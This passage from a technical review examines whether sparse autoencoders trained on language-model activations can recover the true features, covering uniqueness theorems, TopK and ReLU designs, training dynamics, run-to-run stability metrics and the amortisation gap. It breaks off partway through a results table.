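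The proof is geometric. All activations that use the same $k$ atoms of $A$ lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. If the data contain enough of them, at least $k$ independent ones must also share a set of $k$ atoms in $A'$, because there are finitely many such sets. Those atoms of $A'$ then span the same subspace. If two sets of atoms of $A$ have only $a_i$ in common, the spark condition ensures that their subspaces meet only along the line through $a_i$. The matching sets in $A'$ span the same two subspaces, so they must share exactly one atom, which must lie on that line. Repeating this for every $i$ fixes the whole dictionary.

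The theorem supports designs that limit the number of active latents directly, because it covers exact reconstruction under such a limit. It gives no comparable result for an L1 penalty, which allows some reconstruction error to make latent values smaller.

The theorem's assumptions are strict. It requires noiseless data, a learned dictionary with the right number of atoms, a $k$ high enough for every input, and samples that cover every combination of $k$ features. At the size of a real SAE, no dataset could supply enough samples. The results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on low L0 do not contradict the theorem, because it does not cover inputs with more than $k$ active features.

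The requirement to cover every combination excludes ordinary cases, such as concepts that form a hierarchy. In the earlier example, the mixed dictionary containing $f_1$ and the normalised sum of $f_1$ and $f_2$ made an error only when $f_2$ appeared alone. If $f_2$ never appeared without $f_1$, the mixed dictionary would reconstruct every input with one active latent, while the true dictionary would sometimes need two. Likewise, a model with features for "dog" and "poodle" will seldom represent a poodle that is not a dog, so both L0 and L1 reward an SAE for learning a combined atom.

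### Does TopK training meet the conditions?

Song and colleagues go further and argue that TopK training leads an SAE to satisfy the theorem's conditions. TopK keeps at most $k$ latents active by construction, and minimising the loss pushes the reconstruction error toward zero. For the spark condition, they rely on what they call the round-trip property. If $E$ is the encoder, then decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result must give back the same code:

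$$E(Af) = f.$$

The spark condition does follow from this property. Suppose two $k$-sparse codes $f$ and $f'$ decode to the same activation. The encoder receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same output. By the round-trip property, that output equals both $f$ and $f'$, so the two codes are identical.

Song and colleagues derive the round-trip property from two conditions on the trained SAE. It must have zero error on the training data, and every possible $k$-sparse code must be the code of some training activation. If $E(x) = f$ and the error is zero, then $Af = x$, so $E(Af) = E(x) = f$. The argument is attractive because it never refers to the true features. If the conditions hold, any two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must have the same dictionary. If the activations also come from a true dictionary that meets the spark condition, the SAEs learn that dictionary.

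However, the round-trip property fails even in the four-latent SAE from the start of the report, whose atoms are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. With $k = 2$, the code $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ decodes to the activation $(1, 0)$. Encoding this activation gives pre-activations of 1, 0, 0.6 and −0.8. TopK keeps the two largest, so the new code is $(1, 0, 0.6, 0)$. The third latent becomes active because its atom overlaps with the first.

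Training can't fix this when there are more atoms than dimensions. Before selection, the encoder computes $W_{\text{enc}}Af$ plus an offset. For latent $i$'s pre-activation to equal $f_i$ whenever latent $j$ is also active, atom $j$ must contribute nothing to it, because a constant offset can't cancel a contribution that varies with $f_j$. If $k$ is at least 2, every pair of latents is active together in some code, so $W_{\text{enc}}A$ must be the identity matrix. With $M$ latents, the identity has rank $M$, but the rank of $W_{\text{enc}}A$ is at most $n$, the number of activation dimensions. The property therefore requires $M \le n$, whereas an SAE meant to separate features in superposition has $M$ much larger than $n$.

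In the version Song and colleagues analyse, the encoder rows are the atoms, and the property would require all atoms to be perpendicular. They derive the property from two conditions that can't both hold for the SAEs they have in mind.

Random dictionaries satisfy the spark condition without training, but a TopK SAE can't also meet the requirement of zero error. If it reached zero error on data rich enough for the Hillar–Sommer theorem, with a dictionary that met the spark condition, its codes would have to be the true codes up to order and scale. Its encoder would then be inverting $A$ on all of them, which a single linear layer followed by a selection can't do. The uniqueness theorem describes a dictionary paired with an ideal encoder. The shortfall of a fast, learned encoder relative to an ideal one is called the amortisation gap.

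An SAE could still come close to meeting the conditions if its atoms are nearly perpendicular and $k$ is small. The unwanted contributions are then small too, so decoding a code and encoding the result changes it only slightly. Drawing any conclusion from this would require a theorem that bounds how far the dictionary can be from the true features when the conditions hold only approximately, and Song and colleagues don't supply one. A loss that encourages low error doesn't give such a bound by itself, and the errors of real SAEs are far from zero.

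Their synthetic test is still encouraging. They generated activations in 8 dimensions from 16 random features, with 3 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct $k$. The average similarity between learned and true atoms, after one-to-one matching, was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Unrelated atoms overlap a lot in so few dimensions. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the L1 SAE seems to have learned almost nothing.

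Part of the difference may come from the set-up. The feature values were drawn from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU latent can't take a negative value. With only one latent per feature, the L1 SAE couldn't represent much of the data, whatever its penalty. The TopK result is evidence that this design can find true features under good conditions, but the theorem doesn't explain the 0.97, and the comparison with L1 doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

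### Theorems that include the encoder

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, start from an SAE with its actual encoder. They assume that the features are non-negative and independent, and that each is zero with probability $S$. The language model compresses them into fewer dimensions as $x = Af$, using directions learned by a small toy model of superposition. The SAE has no offsets, uses the same weights $W$ to encode and decode, and minimises only the reconstruction error:

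$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Af - W^\top \sigma(WAf) \rVert^2.$$

There is no L1 term or other sparsity penalty. The only source of sparsity is $\sigma$, which is ReLU or TopK.

They argue that $W = A^\top$ minimises this loss, so that the SAE learns the true directions. Even then, the codes can be wrong. With ReLU and unit-length features, latent $i$ has the value

$$\text{ReLU}\Big(f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (a_i \cdot a_j)\, f_j\Big),$$

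and the sum over the other features distorts it. The toy model tends to arrange features in opposite pairs, triangles and other polygons, so the overlaps within a group are negative. Suppose that two features point in opposite directions and have values 0.9 and 0.4. Their latents get the values 0.5 and 0. Cui and colleagues call the first effect feature shrinking and the second feature vanishing. This shrinkage has a different cause from the one described earlier, since there is no L1 penalty to produce it.

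An SAE can fail to recover the true features because of its own encoder or because the information is already lost in the language model. With the opposite pair, the activation contains only the difference, 0.5, and the first feature alone at 0.5 would give the same activation, so no SAE could recover the two values. With three directions 120° apart, the activation does determine the feature values if at most two of the features can be active. When those values are 1, 0.4 and 0, the SAE still returns 0.8, 0 and 0, but a better encoder would return the correct code.

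The proof that $W = A^\top$ is a minimum has a gap. Cui and colleagues show that the reconstruction error averages to zero in each dimension and conclude that the gradient is zero. But the gradient multiplies each error by the activity of the latents before averaging, so it can be nonzero even when the average error is zero. Even a zero gradient wouldn't prove that the point is a minimum. The conclusion still holds for opposite pairs because their reconstruction is exact, but the theorem remains unproved for triangles and larger polygons.

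Their recovery result applies when $S$ approaches 1, which they call extreme sparsity. Nearly every non-zero input then contains a single feature, so inputs with two or more hardly affect the loss. For an input that contains only feature $i$, latent $i$ receives the correct value, and every other latent receives $f_i$ times its overlap with $a_i$. If all these overlaps are zero or negative, ReLU sets the other latents to zero and the reconstruction is perfect. If any overlap is positive, ReLU fails because it leaves that latent active. TopK with $k = 1$ still works because it keeps only the largest latent, which is latent $i$, since the atoms have unit length and $a_i$ therefore overlaps with itself more than with any other atom.

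Extreme sparsity is a demanding condition. With 200 features, the number in the paper's synthetic experiments, an average of two are active at $S = 0.99$, and only 31% of the non-zero inputs contain exactly one. That share reaches 99% at $S = 0.9999$, where 98% of all inputs have no active features. Language-model activations are far from this sparse if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that a layer of Gemma 2 2B needs an L0 of around 200.

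The condition on overlaps is a second obstacle for ReLU. In $n$ dimensions, at most $2n$ directions can have overlaps that are all zero or negative. The limit for GPT-2 Small is therefore 1,536 features, which is low for a theory of superposition. TopK thus does better than ReLU in this analysis.

Cui and colleagues also claim that the solution is unique when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, but this is false for plain ReLU. Suppose the four features are $e_1$, $-e_1$, $e_2$ and $-e_2$. A dictionary that rotates all four by the same angle can still reconstruct every vector in the plane perfectly. At 45°, for example, it reconstructs $e_1$ by activating two latents at 0.71 each. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore have zero loss, and only one of them (up to order) contains the true features. The published proof works through a case with two perpendicular features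 and then extends the conclusion to all dictionaries.

In the counterexample, the true dictionary represents $e_1$ with one latent whose activation is 1, while the rotated one needs two latents whose activations sum to 1.41. An L1 penalty, a penalty on the number of active latents, or TopK with $k = 1$ would each favor the true dictionary. ReLU alone makes many latents inactive, but identifying the features also requires something in the design that rewards sparser codes.

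For data that are less sparse, they propose a change to the loss. Let $r = f - \sigma(WAf)$ be the error in the feature values, which nobody can measure on a real model. At $W = A^\top$, the ordinary loss differs from the average of $\lVert r \rVert^2$ by the average of

$$r^\top (A^\top A - I)\, r.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $A^\top A$ are the overlaps between features, so superposition makes the loss that training minimises differ from the one researchers care about. The reweighted SAE multiplies the reconstruction error in each activation dimension by a separate weight, which replaces $A^\top A$ with $A^\top \Gamma^2 A$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of weights. The weights should be near 1 for dimensions that respond to one feature and smaller for those that mix many. The synthetic experiments use each dimension's variance as a proxy for how few features it mixes.

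No choice of weights can eliminate the difference for every possible $r$, because $A^\top \Gamma^2 A$ has rank at most $n$ and so can't equal the identity when there are more features than dimensions. Reweighting can still reduce the difference, and the experiments suggest that it does. On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAEs had lower error in the feature values when sparsity was low, with similar reconstruction error. In a test with TopK SAEs trained on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, a second language model described each latent and predicted its activity from the description. Reweighting raised the accuracy of these predictions by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This gain in interpretability doesn't establish that the latents are closer to the model's own features.

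### Minima where training can stop

A recovery theorem about the lowest point of the loss is useful only if training reaches that point, and it can fail to. For example, suppose that 60% of activations equal $f_1$ and 40% equal $f_2$, two perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE without offsets has two ReLU latents, each with the same weights for encoding and decoding. The true dictionary gives zero error. But if latent 2 points along $-(f_1 + f_2)$ at the start of training, its pre-activation is negative on every input, so it never activates and receives no gradient. Latent 1 does best on its own by pointing at $f_1$, which leaves an average error of 0.4. No small change to the weights reduces this error, so training stops with one feature missing and one latent dead.

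This is a spurious minimum, a point that is optimal among its neighbours but worse than the true solution. Some parts of SAE training can be seen as ways to avoid such points. For example, Gao and colleagues add a loss term for dead latents. Here it would train latent 2 on the remaining error, which is exactly $f_2$, and so move the latent toward the missing feature. Training can also get stuck for reasons other than dead latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature model, starting with too low an L0 did lasting damage.

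A test by Wang and colleagues shows that the problem also arises on data that suit the theory. They prove a recovery theorem for what they call an ordered SAE, in which every prefix of the dictionary contributes to the loss, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. The theorem rests on the spark condition and avoids the difficulty with the round trip by allowing the encoder to be any function. They then trained ordinary SAEs, with ordinary encoders, on 100,000 activations, each built from five of 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions. Some atoms were active far more often than others. The atoms almost certainly have a spark of 81, well above the required 10.

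The plain TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.479 to the true atoms after one-to-one matching. Random directions would score around 0.25, so these SAEs had learned something, but most of the dictionary was wrong. The ordered SAEs reached 0.814, with less than a third of the reconstruction error (0.0073 against 0.0257). Ordering changes only the loss and the training schedule, so a plain SAE with the same number of latents could have represented the ordered SAE's solution, with the same lower error. The uniqueness of the true dictionary didn't help the plain SAEs because it applies only at the minimum, which their training never got near.

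### Recovery with an unknown number of features

A guarantee about the training procedure itself would avoid the problem of spurious minima. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) offer what they believe is the first such guarantee for an SAE. They model each activation as a combination of a few features with non-negative coefficients. There may be many more features than dimensions, and the SAE's designer doesn't need to know how many there are.

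That last point requires a looser definition of identifiability, because dictionaries of different sizes can't match one to one. Under this definition, called $\varepsilon$-identifiability, the features are identifiable if the atoms of any other dictionary that explains the same data can be sorted into groups, one for each true feature. Some non-negative combination of the atoms in each group must have a cosine similarity of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ with the group's true feature. The other dictionary may therefore split a feature into several atoms, as long as they can be combined to approximate its direction.

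This is a sensible response to feature splitting, but the definition allows the individual pieces to point well away from the true feature. If the true feature is $(1, 0)$, two atoms at 30° on either side of it pass the test with $\varepsilon = 0$, because their sum points exactly along the feature, although each atom's similarity with it is only about 0.87. At 60° on either side, the similarity drops to 0.5 and the pair still passes. Someone who interprets latents one at a time would want a stricter definition.

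The training method is called bias adaptation. It has no L1 penalty and no fixed $k$. Gradient descent trains all the weights except the latents' offsets, or biases, which a separate rule adjusts every 50 steps to control how often each latent fires. For latent $m$ with target frequency $p$, the rule has two parts:

- If the latent is active on more than a fraction $p$ of recent inputs, lower its bias by a small multiple of its largest recent pre-activation.
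- If it is active on fewer than about one in a million, raise its bias by a small multiple of the average largest pre-activation in its group.

The bias stays fixed between these limits, so the target works as a ceiling. The rule also keeps every bias between −1 and 0.

This can separate features because a latent's strongest responses usually come from inputs that contain its own feature, while overlap with other features produces weaker ones. Lowering the bias removes the weak responses first. The latent then learns mostly from inputs that contain its feature, which moves its weights closer to that feature and sharpens the separation. The rule also raises the bias of a latent that never fires, which can revive it if the bias has fallen too low. This would not revive the dead latent in the example above, because its pre-activations are negative even at a bias of zero, the highest value the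 rule allows.

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version recovers all the features when the data follow their model and meet further conditions. Their proof follows the weights through training instead of examining the minima of a loss. A wide SAE starts with some latents that are, by chance, comparatively well aligned with each feature. The pre-activations are approximately Gaussian, so they can calculate how much each training step improves the alignment and follow the improvement until the latent converges on the feature. An argument of this kind can show that training reaches the true features, which uniqueness theorems leave out. It also suggests that a penalty can control how often each latent fires across inputs instead of how many latents fire on each input.

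In practice, common and rare features need different target frequencies, so the full method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different targets. By default there are ten groups, with targets from 0.1 down to 0.001. Chen and colleagues tested the method on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using SAEs with about 66,000 latents. Its reconstruction error was close to that of TopK at the same sparsity and lower than that of L1. The method also did better than the single-group version in every experiment, but the recovery theorem has been proved only for the single-group version.

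## The view that a design should give the same result on every training run

Some researchers want to judge a design by its stability, meaning how closely the results agree when the same design is trained on the same activations with only the random seed changed. They favor this criterion because they can measure it directly, whereas the recovery theorems depend on true features that nobody can observe in a language model.

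Song and colleagues argue that researchers can't build on findings that change with the seed. If a latent appears in only one run, its description may reflect that run as much as the language model. Labelling latents also takes a lot of work, and with an unstable design researchers have to repeat it after every training run. Their third argument is about SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders can see the dictionary and the descriptions but not the data. A latent that reappears in every run is less likely to be an accident of training, so outsiders have more reason to trust its description.

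They add that many applications already rely on stability. Steering, for example, changes a model's behaviour by turning a chosen latent up or down, which makes sense only if the latent is well defined.

Stability also bears on correctness. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs find different mechanisms in the same model, they can't both be right. For example, if two matched atoms are 60° apart, at least one must be 30° or more from the feature they are both meant to represent. This reasoning fails if the atoms represent different features. An SAE with fewer latents than the model has features might learn one correct subset in one run and another in the next. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, because two runs can make the same mistake.

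A common objection is that exploratory work doesn't need stable features. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is useful for exploration, but they want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability. They answer the objection that circuits and other high-level structures matter more than single features by arguing that a circuit is hard to verify if its parts change from run to run.

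### Scoring agreement between dictionaries

Song and colleagues measure stability with PW-MCC, the average similarity of two dictionaries after the best one-to-one matching. For dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $M$ atoms each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert a_i \rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)} \rVert},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the atoms. With synthetic data they also compute GT-MCC, which replaces $A'$ with the true features. If the two dictionaries differ in size, GT-MCC averages over as many pairs as the smaller one allows.

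In the synthetic test described earlier, TopK had a GT-MCC of 0.97 and the standard L1 design had 0.63. Song and colleagues also trained each design five times and compared the runs. Agreement between runs, measured by PW-MCC, rose along with GT-MCC during training and ended close to it. They conclude that this agreement can be used as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown.

Geometry explains part of this link. A similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14°, so if every atom in both runs is that close to its true feature, matched atoms are at most 28° apart and PW-MCC is at least 0.88. This bound holds only if both runs have one atom for each feature, which is unlikely in a language model.

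### When accurate dictionaries disagree

Song and colleagues next gave a TopK SAE 160 latents for 80 features, twice as many as it needed. Recovery was still high, with a GT-MCC of 0.95, but PW-MCC was only 0.77. They attribute the difference to selection ambiguity, meaning that when several latents could represent the same feature, different runs can produce different sets.

For example, suppose the data contain one feature, at 0° in a plane, and each SAE has two latents. The first run learns atoms at 0° and 40°, and the second learns atoms at 0° and −40°. Both runs learn the feature exactly, so both have a GT-MCC of 1. Pairing the two 0° atoms leaves two atoms 80° apart, for an average similarity of 0.59. Pairing each 0° atom with the other run's second atom gives 0.77, so the matching algorithm chooses that pairing. PW-MCC is therefore 0.77, even though both runs learned the same atom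 for the feature.

The two scores also average over different latents. In the experiment, GT-MCC includes only the 80 latents matched to true features, while PW-MCC includes all 160. Some of the difference between 0.95 and 0.77 may therefore come from surplus latents that match nothing well. To check for selection ambiguity more directly, Song and colleagues compared the latents that best matched the true features with those that best matched another run. The two groups overlapped more as training continued, but never completely, which supports their explanation.

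Both scores fell when the SAE had too few latents. An SAE with 80 latents for 800 features had a GT-MCC of 0.75 and a PW-MCC of 0.60. However, high similarity is easy to reach by chance in a low-dimensional space. In a version of the experiment with 20-dimensional activations, the scores were 0.74 and 0.62. By a rough calculation, random dictionaries of the same sizes would score about 0.67 and 0.53, so these SAEs had learned little.

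### Common and rare features

Features in language are far from equally common. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 synthetic features into ten groups of 80 and made some groups much more common than others. They then trained SAEs with 80 latents and counted how many latents matched features in each group. The number of latents $D_i$ matched to group $i$ roughly followed

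$$D_i \propto p_i^{\beta},$$

where $p_i$ is the group's frequency and $\beta$ was between about 1.3 and 1.5. With a $\beta$ of 1.4, a group that appears twice as often gets about 2.6 times as many latents.

Song and colleagues infer that a single SAE can have surplus latents for common features and too few for rare ones. Instability would then come from selection ambiguity among common features and lack of capacity for rare ones. This experiment demonstrates only the lack of capacity, because every group had fewer latents than features. Under Zipf's law, the fitted formula gives about 36 latents to the most common group and fewer than two to the rarest. Recovery was better for the common groups.

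In a larger simulation with 400,000 features, latents that were active more often agreed better between runs. The relationship was weak for SAEs with 80 or 160 latents and strong for those with 10,000, apparently because the larger SAEs had enough latents to learn moderately common features as well.

### Agreement on language-model activations

Song and colleagues then trained seven designs on activations from two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They used 16,384 latents and three seeds per design on Pythia, and 65,536 latents and two seeds per design on Gemma. P-Anneal, the only design in the table not described earlier, starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into one closer to counting active latents.

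| Design | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Chance has little effect on these scores, because random dictionaries of the Pythia size would score only about 0.14. TopK's scores are good evidence that independent runs can agree much more than critics had suggested. Some critics had reported an overlap of only about 30% for standard SAEs. The ranking of the other designs is less certain, because JumpReLU was almost as unstable as the L1 design on Pythia but about as stable as BatchTopK on Gemma.

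Dead latents also weaken the comparison, because the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs had many of them on Pythia. A dead latent's atom is not expected to match any atom in another run, so it lowers PW-MCC without affecting any code. Song and colleagues also did not compare the designs at equal L0, because they chose each design's sparsity setting by its PW-MCC. On Pythia, TopK did best at $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have scored higher.

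That is a problem if PW-MCC is also used to choose $k$, as Song and colleagues recommend. On layer 12 of Gemma, the best of their six values was $k = 80$. For the same layer, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated a correct L0 of 200 to 250 from the overlap between atoms. The SAEs differed in size, so the estimates are not strictly comparable, but the two measures, neither of which needs labels, produced quite different values.

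The synthetic evidence for choosing $k$ this way is also thin. In a test with 40 features, 8 of them active at a time, recovery peaked at $k = 8$ and fell faster below that value than above it. But the published curve shows GT-MCC rather than PW-MCC. The activations had only 8 dimensions, so almost any 8 atoms could have reconstructed any activation exactly. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too low.

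On Pythia, as in the simulations, common latents agreed more than rare ones. The average similarity was 0.51 for TopK latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million, 0.84 for the largest group (54 to 1,200 tokens per million), and 0.96 for the 33 most common latents. The measure may exaggerate this trend because it assigns each pair the lower of its two frequencies, and when two unrelated latents are paired, there is a good chance that at least one is rare.

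The instability of rare latents may matter less than one would expect from how many there are. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and next-token prediction, and that the unstable ones were mostly rare and responded to surface details of the text.

Song and colleagues also tested whether similar atoms have similar meanings. GPT-4.1 described each latent from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, then rated the similarity of the descriptions in each matched pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, averaged 8.3. No group of less similar pairs averaged more than 4.1. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

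One of the exceptions was a pair of latents that both responded to the word "yellow". Their descriptions received a rating of 9, although the cosine similarity of their atoms was between 0.34 and 0.58, below the usual cutoff of 0.7 for a match. Cosine similarity can therefore miss latents that have the same function. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output, alongside the number with similar atoms.

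### Stable dictionaries can have unstable codes

PW-MCC compares atoms, but researchers also use codes, for example to find the inputs on which a latent is active. Nelson and colleagues therefore require both to be stable. Their criterion is statistical identifiability, which means that independent training runs are guaranteed to give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes. In symbols, two SAEs with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ must satisfy

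$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\,\Pi^\top \rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

for almost every activation $x$. The matrix $\Pi$ reorders the latents and flips signs where necessary. The same $\Pi$ has to work for the dictionary and for every code. The criterion is useful only if the tolerances $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small. Unlike structural identifiability, it makes no reference to true features.

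Two SAEs can learn the same atoms and still encode an input differently. Suppose both have the four atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$, and each uses two latents per input. The activation $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first two atoms and also, up to rounding, 0.75 times the sum of the last two. One SAE could use the first pair and the other the second, so their codes would share no active latent even though PW-MCC would be 1.

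Nelson and colleagues generalise this example in an impossibility theorem. For every $k$ of at least 2, there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. This is weaker than their summary that SAEs are "highly unstable". The proof uses a specially built dictionary whose atoms all lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and it allows any continuous encoder, while trained SAEs normally have a simple one. The theorem proves that having the same dictionary doesn't guarantee having the same codes, but experiments are needed to measure how much the codes of trained SAEs differ.

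Some researchers partly address this gap with stricter matching. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as shared only if its atom and encoder row both match those of the same latent in the other run, each with a similarity above 0.7.

### A measurable version of restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property (RIP) would rule out examples like this one, but it has to hold for every set of $2k$ atoms. With 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$, there are about $10^{170}$ such sets.

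Nelson and colleagues replace it with approximate RIP, which covers only combinations that occur in the data. Take the codes of any two inputs and let $S$ be the set of latents active in at least one of them. Approximate RIP requires

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every code $z$ that uses only latents in $S$. Two inputs are enough because the difference between their codes uses only those latents. The price is that any guarantee applies only to data like those on which the condition was checked.

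To measure how well a dictionary meets the condition, they use the table of inner products between the atoms in $S$. If the atoms are perpendicular, all the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table are 1, and the dictionary preserves lengths exactly. The score is the average squared departure from 1, which for unit-length atoms depends only on how much they overlap:

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i - 1)^2 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j}(d_i \cdot d_j)^2.$$

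For two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.36 and the smallest possible $\delta$ is 0.6. Comparing all pairs of inputs would take too long, so Nelson and colleagues take one input at a time and let $S$ contain the $2k$ latents with the largest pre-activations, which tend to be the easiest to confuse with one another. A single multiplication by random noise then gives an unbiased estimate of the score, and this takes little enough computation to include in the training loss.

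A low score doesn't guarantee approximate RIP, because the score is an average and the condition concerns the worst case. If $S$ contains 80 atoms, all perpendicular except for one pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the score is only 0.025. But $\delta$ is at least 0.99, because the two nearly identical atoms can almost cancel each other.

### The near-identifiability theorem

Approximate RIP is one condition of a theorem that guarantees near agreement between two SAEs. The other main conditions are as follows.

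- The reconstruction error is below a fixed limit $\epsilon$ on every input.
- For every latent, two inputs exist whose codes share that latent and no other.
- Among inputs with the same active latents, the latent values vary in all $k$ dimensions. A number $\zeta$ measures how much they vary.

The second condition fails if one latent is never active without another, as in the earlier example of poodles and dogs.

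The proof extends the earlier geometric argument for dictionary learning to imperfect reconstructions. Activations with the same active latents now lie only close to a $k$-dimensional flat patch, but when both SAEs have low error, each patch of one must lie close to a patch of the other. Approximate RIP keeps different patches apart, so this matching is unambiguous. The atoms where matching patches meet must then point in nearly the same direction. The distance between them is at most

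$$2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

A similar bound applies to the codes. Both bounds shrink to zero as the error does, with everything else held fixed.

Nelson and colleagues found a mistake in the published version of the theorem while translating the proof, with the help of an AI model, into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Their original assumption about variation was too weak, so they replaced it with a stronger one. The computer-checked version covers the matching of patches and atoms but assumes part of the repaired step without proving it.

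The theorem requires a much smaller reconstruction error than real SAEs achieve. In the best case, where $\delta = 0$, the limit on $\epsilon$ is $\zeta/(24\sqrt{k})$. Nelson and colleagues scale their inputs to length 1, so $\zeta$ can be at most about 1. With $k = 40$, the error must then be below about 0.007 on every input. Their most accurate SAE on Pythia has a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.38. The theorem gives a reason to expect that lower error and less overlap between atoms will help, but it guarantees nothing about SAEs with errors this large.

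### The amortisation gap

Low error also requires an encoder that can find good codes. The traditional method, sparse coding, solves a separate optimisation problem for every input. An SAE instead learns one encoder and applies it to every input, which is much faster but less accurate. That loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap, which for a fixed dictionary $D$ equals

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - Df(x) \rVert^2 - \min_{\lVert z \rVert_0 \le k} \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2\Big],$$

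the encoder's average error minus the lowest error that any code with $k$ active latents could reach.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than activation dimensions and at least two features can be active together. This follows from the rank limit described earlier. The theorem covers all possible sparse codes, so an encoder could still do well on the codes that actually occur.

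Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the effect on synthetic data with 768-dimensional activations. They trained SAEs, froze the dictionaries and re-optimised each input's code. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 latents, the correlation between the learned and true latent values rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 features and 12,288 latents, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the dictionary was wrong. A better encoder added after training can therefore improve the codes but can't correct a bad dictionary.

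### Three changes to a TopK SAE

Nelson and colleagues combine these ideas in the identifiable SAE, or iSAE, which changes a TopK SAE in up to three ways.

The first change is to allow negative latent values by using AbsTopK, which removes the need for pairs of opposite atoms. Such pairs violate approximate RIP when both atoms belong to $S$, because giving them equal nonzero values produces zero.

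The second change adds the overlap score $\mathcal{R}$ to the training loss, with a weight of 0.1. This improves the conditioning of the dictionary by discouraging overlap between atoms that the SAE is likely to use together or confuse.

The third change, used only in a version called iSAE-ME, replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps:

$$z^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\big(S_{\text{enc}}\, z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0.$$

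The learned matrix $S_{\text{enc}}$ uses each latent's value to correct the others. Suppose an SAE has the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, both latents may be active, and the input is $(1, 0)$. The first step gives the code $(1, 0.6)$, where the 0.6 comes only from the overlap between the atoms. If $S_{\text{enc}}$ subtracts 0.6 times each latent's current value from the other's first-step value, the next codes are $(0.64, 0)$, $(1, 0.22)$, $(0.87, 0)$ and $(1, 0.08)$. After five steps, the false activation has almost disappeared.

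The multistep encoder increased training time by only 10–15% at 4,096 latents, and Nelson and colleagues say that all three changes scale well. But a full matrix connecting every latent to every other has 16.8 million entries at that size, more than five times as many as $W$. Doubling the number of latents quadruples the number of entries, so the matrix's size could become a serious obstacle for very large dictionaries.

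### Near-perfect stability on synthetic data only

Nelson and colleagues compared plain TopK with three versions that add the changes one after another, all with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$. The synthetic data had 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, and the real activations came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. They matched the latents of two runs and calculated code overlap, shown in the table below, as the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one.

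| Design | Squared error, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Squared error, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
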